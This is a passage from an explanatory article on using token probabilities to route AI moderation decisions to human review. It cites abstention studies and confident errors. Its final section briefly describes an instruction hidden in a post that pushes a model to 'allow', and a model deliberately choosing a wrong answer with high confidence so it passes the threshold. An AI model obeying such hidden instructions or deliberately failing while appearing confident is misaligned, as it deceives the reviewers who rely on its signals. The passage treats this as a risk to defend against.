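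Developers who run an open model on their own computers can always read its token probabilities. If the vendor of a hosted model withdrew access to them, a review system that relies on them would lose its signal for when to defer to a human. Auditors would be affected too. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that displays token probabilities to people checking a model's answers, including compliance officers who don't program, but the tool can't display probabilities that a vendor withholds.

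### Confident mistakes and deliberate failures

Full access to the probabilities doesn't help catch errors whose probabilities are as high as those of right answers. In the recalculation for GPT-4o mini, using the top-option probability to decide what to defer sent 38% of the text decisions to people but still missed about 32 of the 135 errors. Nearly a quarter of the errors were therefore among the 62% of decisions with the highest top-option probabilities. A higher threshold would catch some of them but would also send many more right answers to review.

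Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied a related failure, models answering questions that have no answer or lack the necessary information. They tested ten open models on three sets of questions. Before the model wrote anything, they compared the highest logit among tokens that begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Unsure", with the highest logit among all other tokens. The gap separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of .81, but the models still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

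Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on activity inside the model. Its choices between answering and abstaining were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the logits were. The model's internal state therefore contains some information about unanswerable questions that doesn't fully reach its output probabilities. Developers can use that information only if they have access to the model's internals, which providers of hosted models rarely give.

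Some failures occur even when the model is confident. If a moderation policy wrongly permits a harmful kind of post, a model that follows the policy correctly can allow those posts with high confidence. Someone could also hide an instruction in a post that makes the model assign a high probability to "allow".

A model that deliberately chose a wrong option could also give it a probability of .99, and the answer would pass a confidence threshold. Random checks of accepted cases may find such failures, and people can test the system on cases with known answers.
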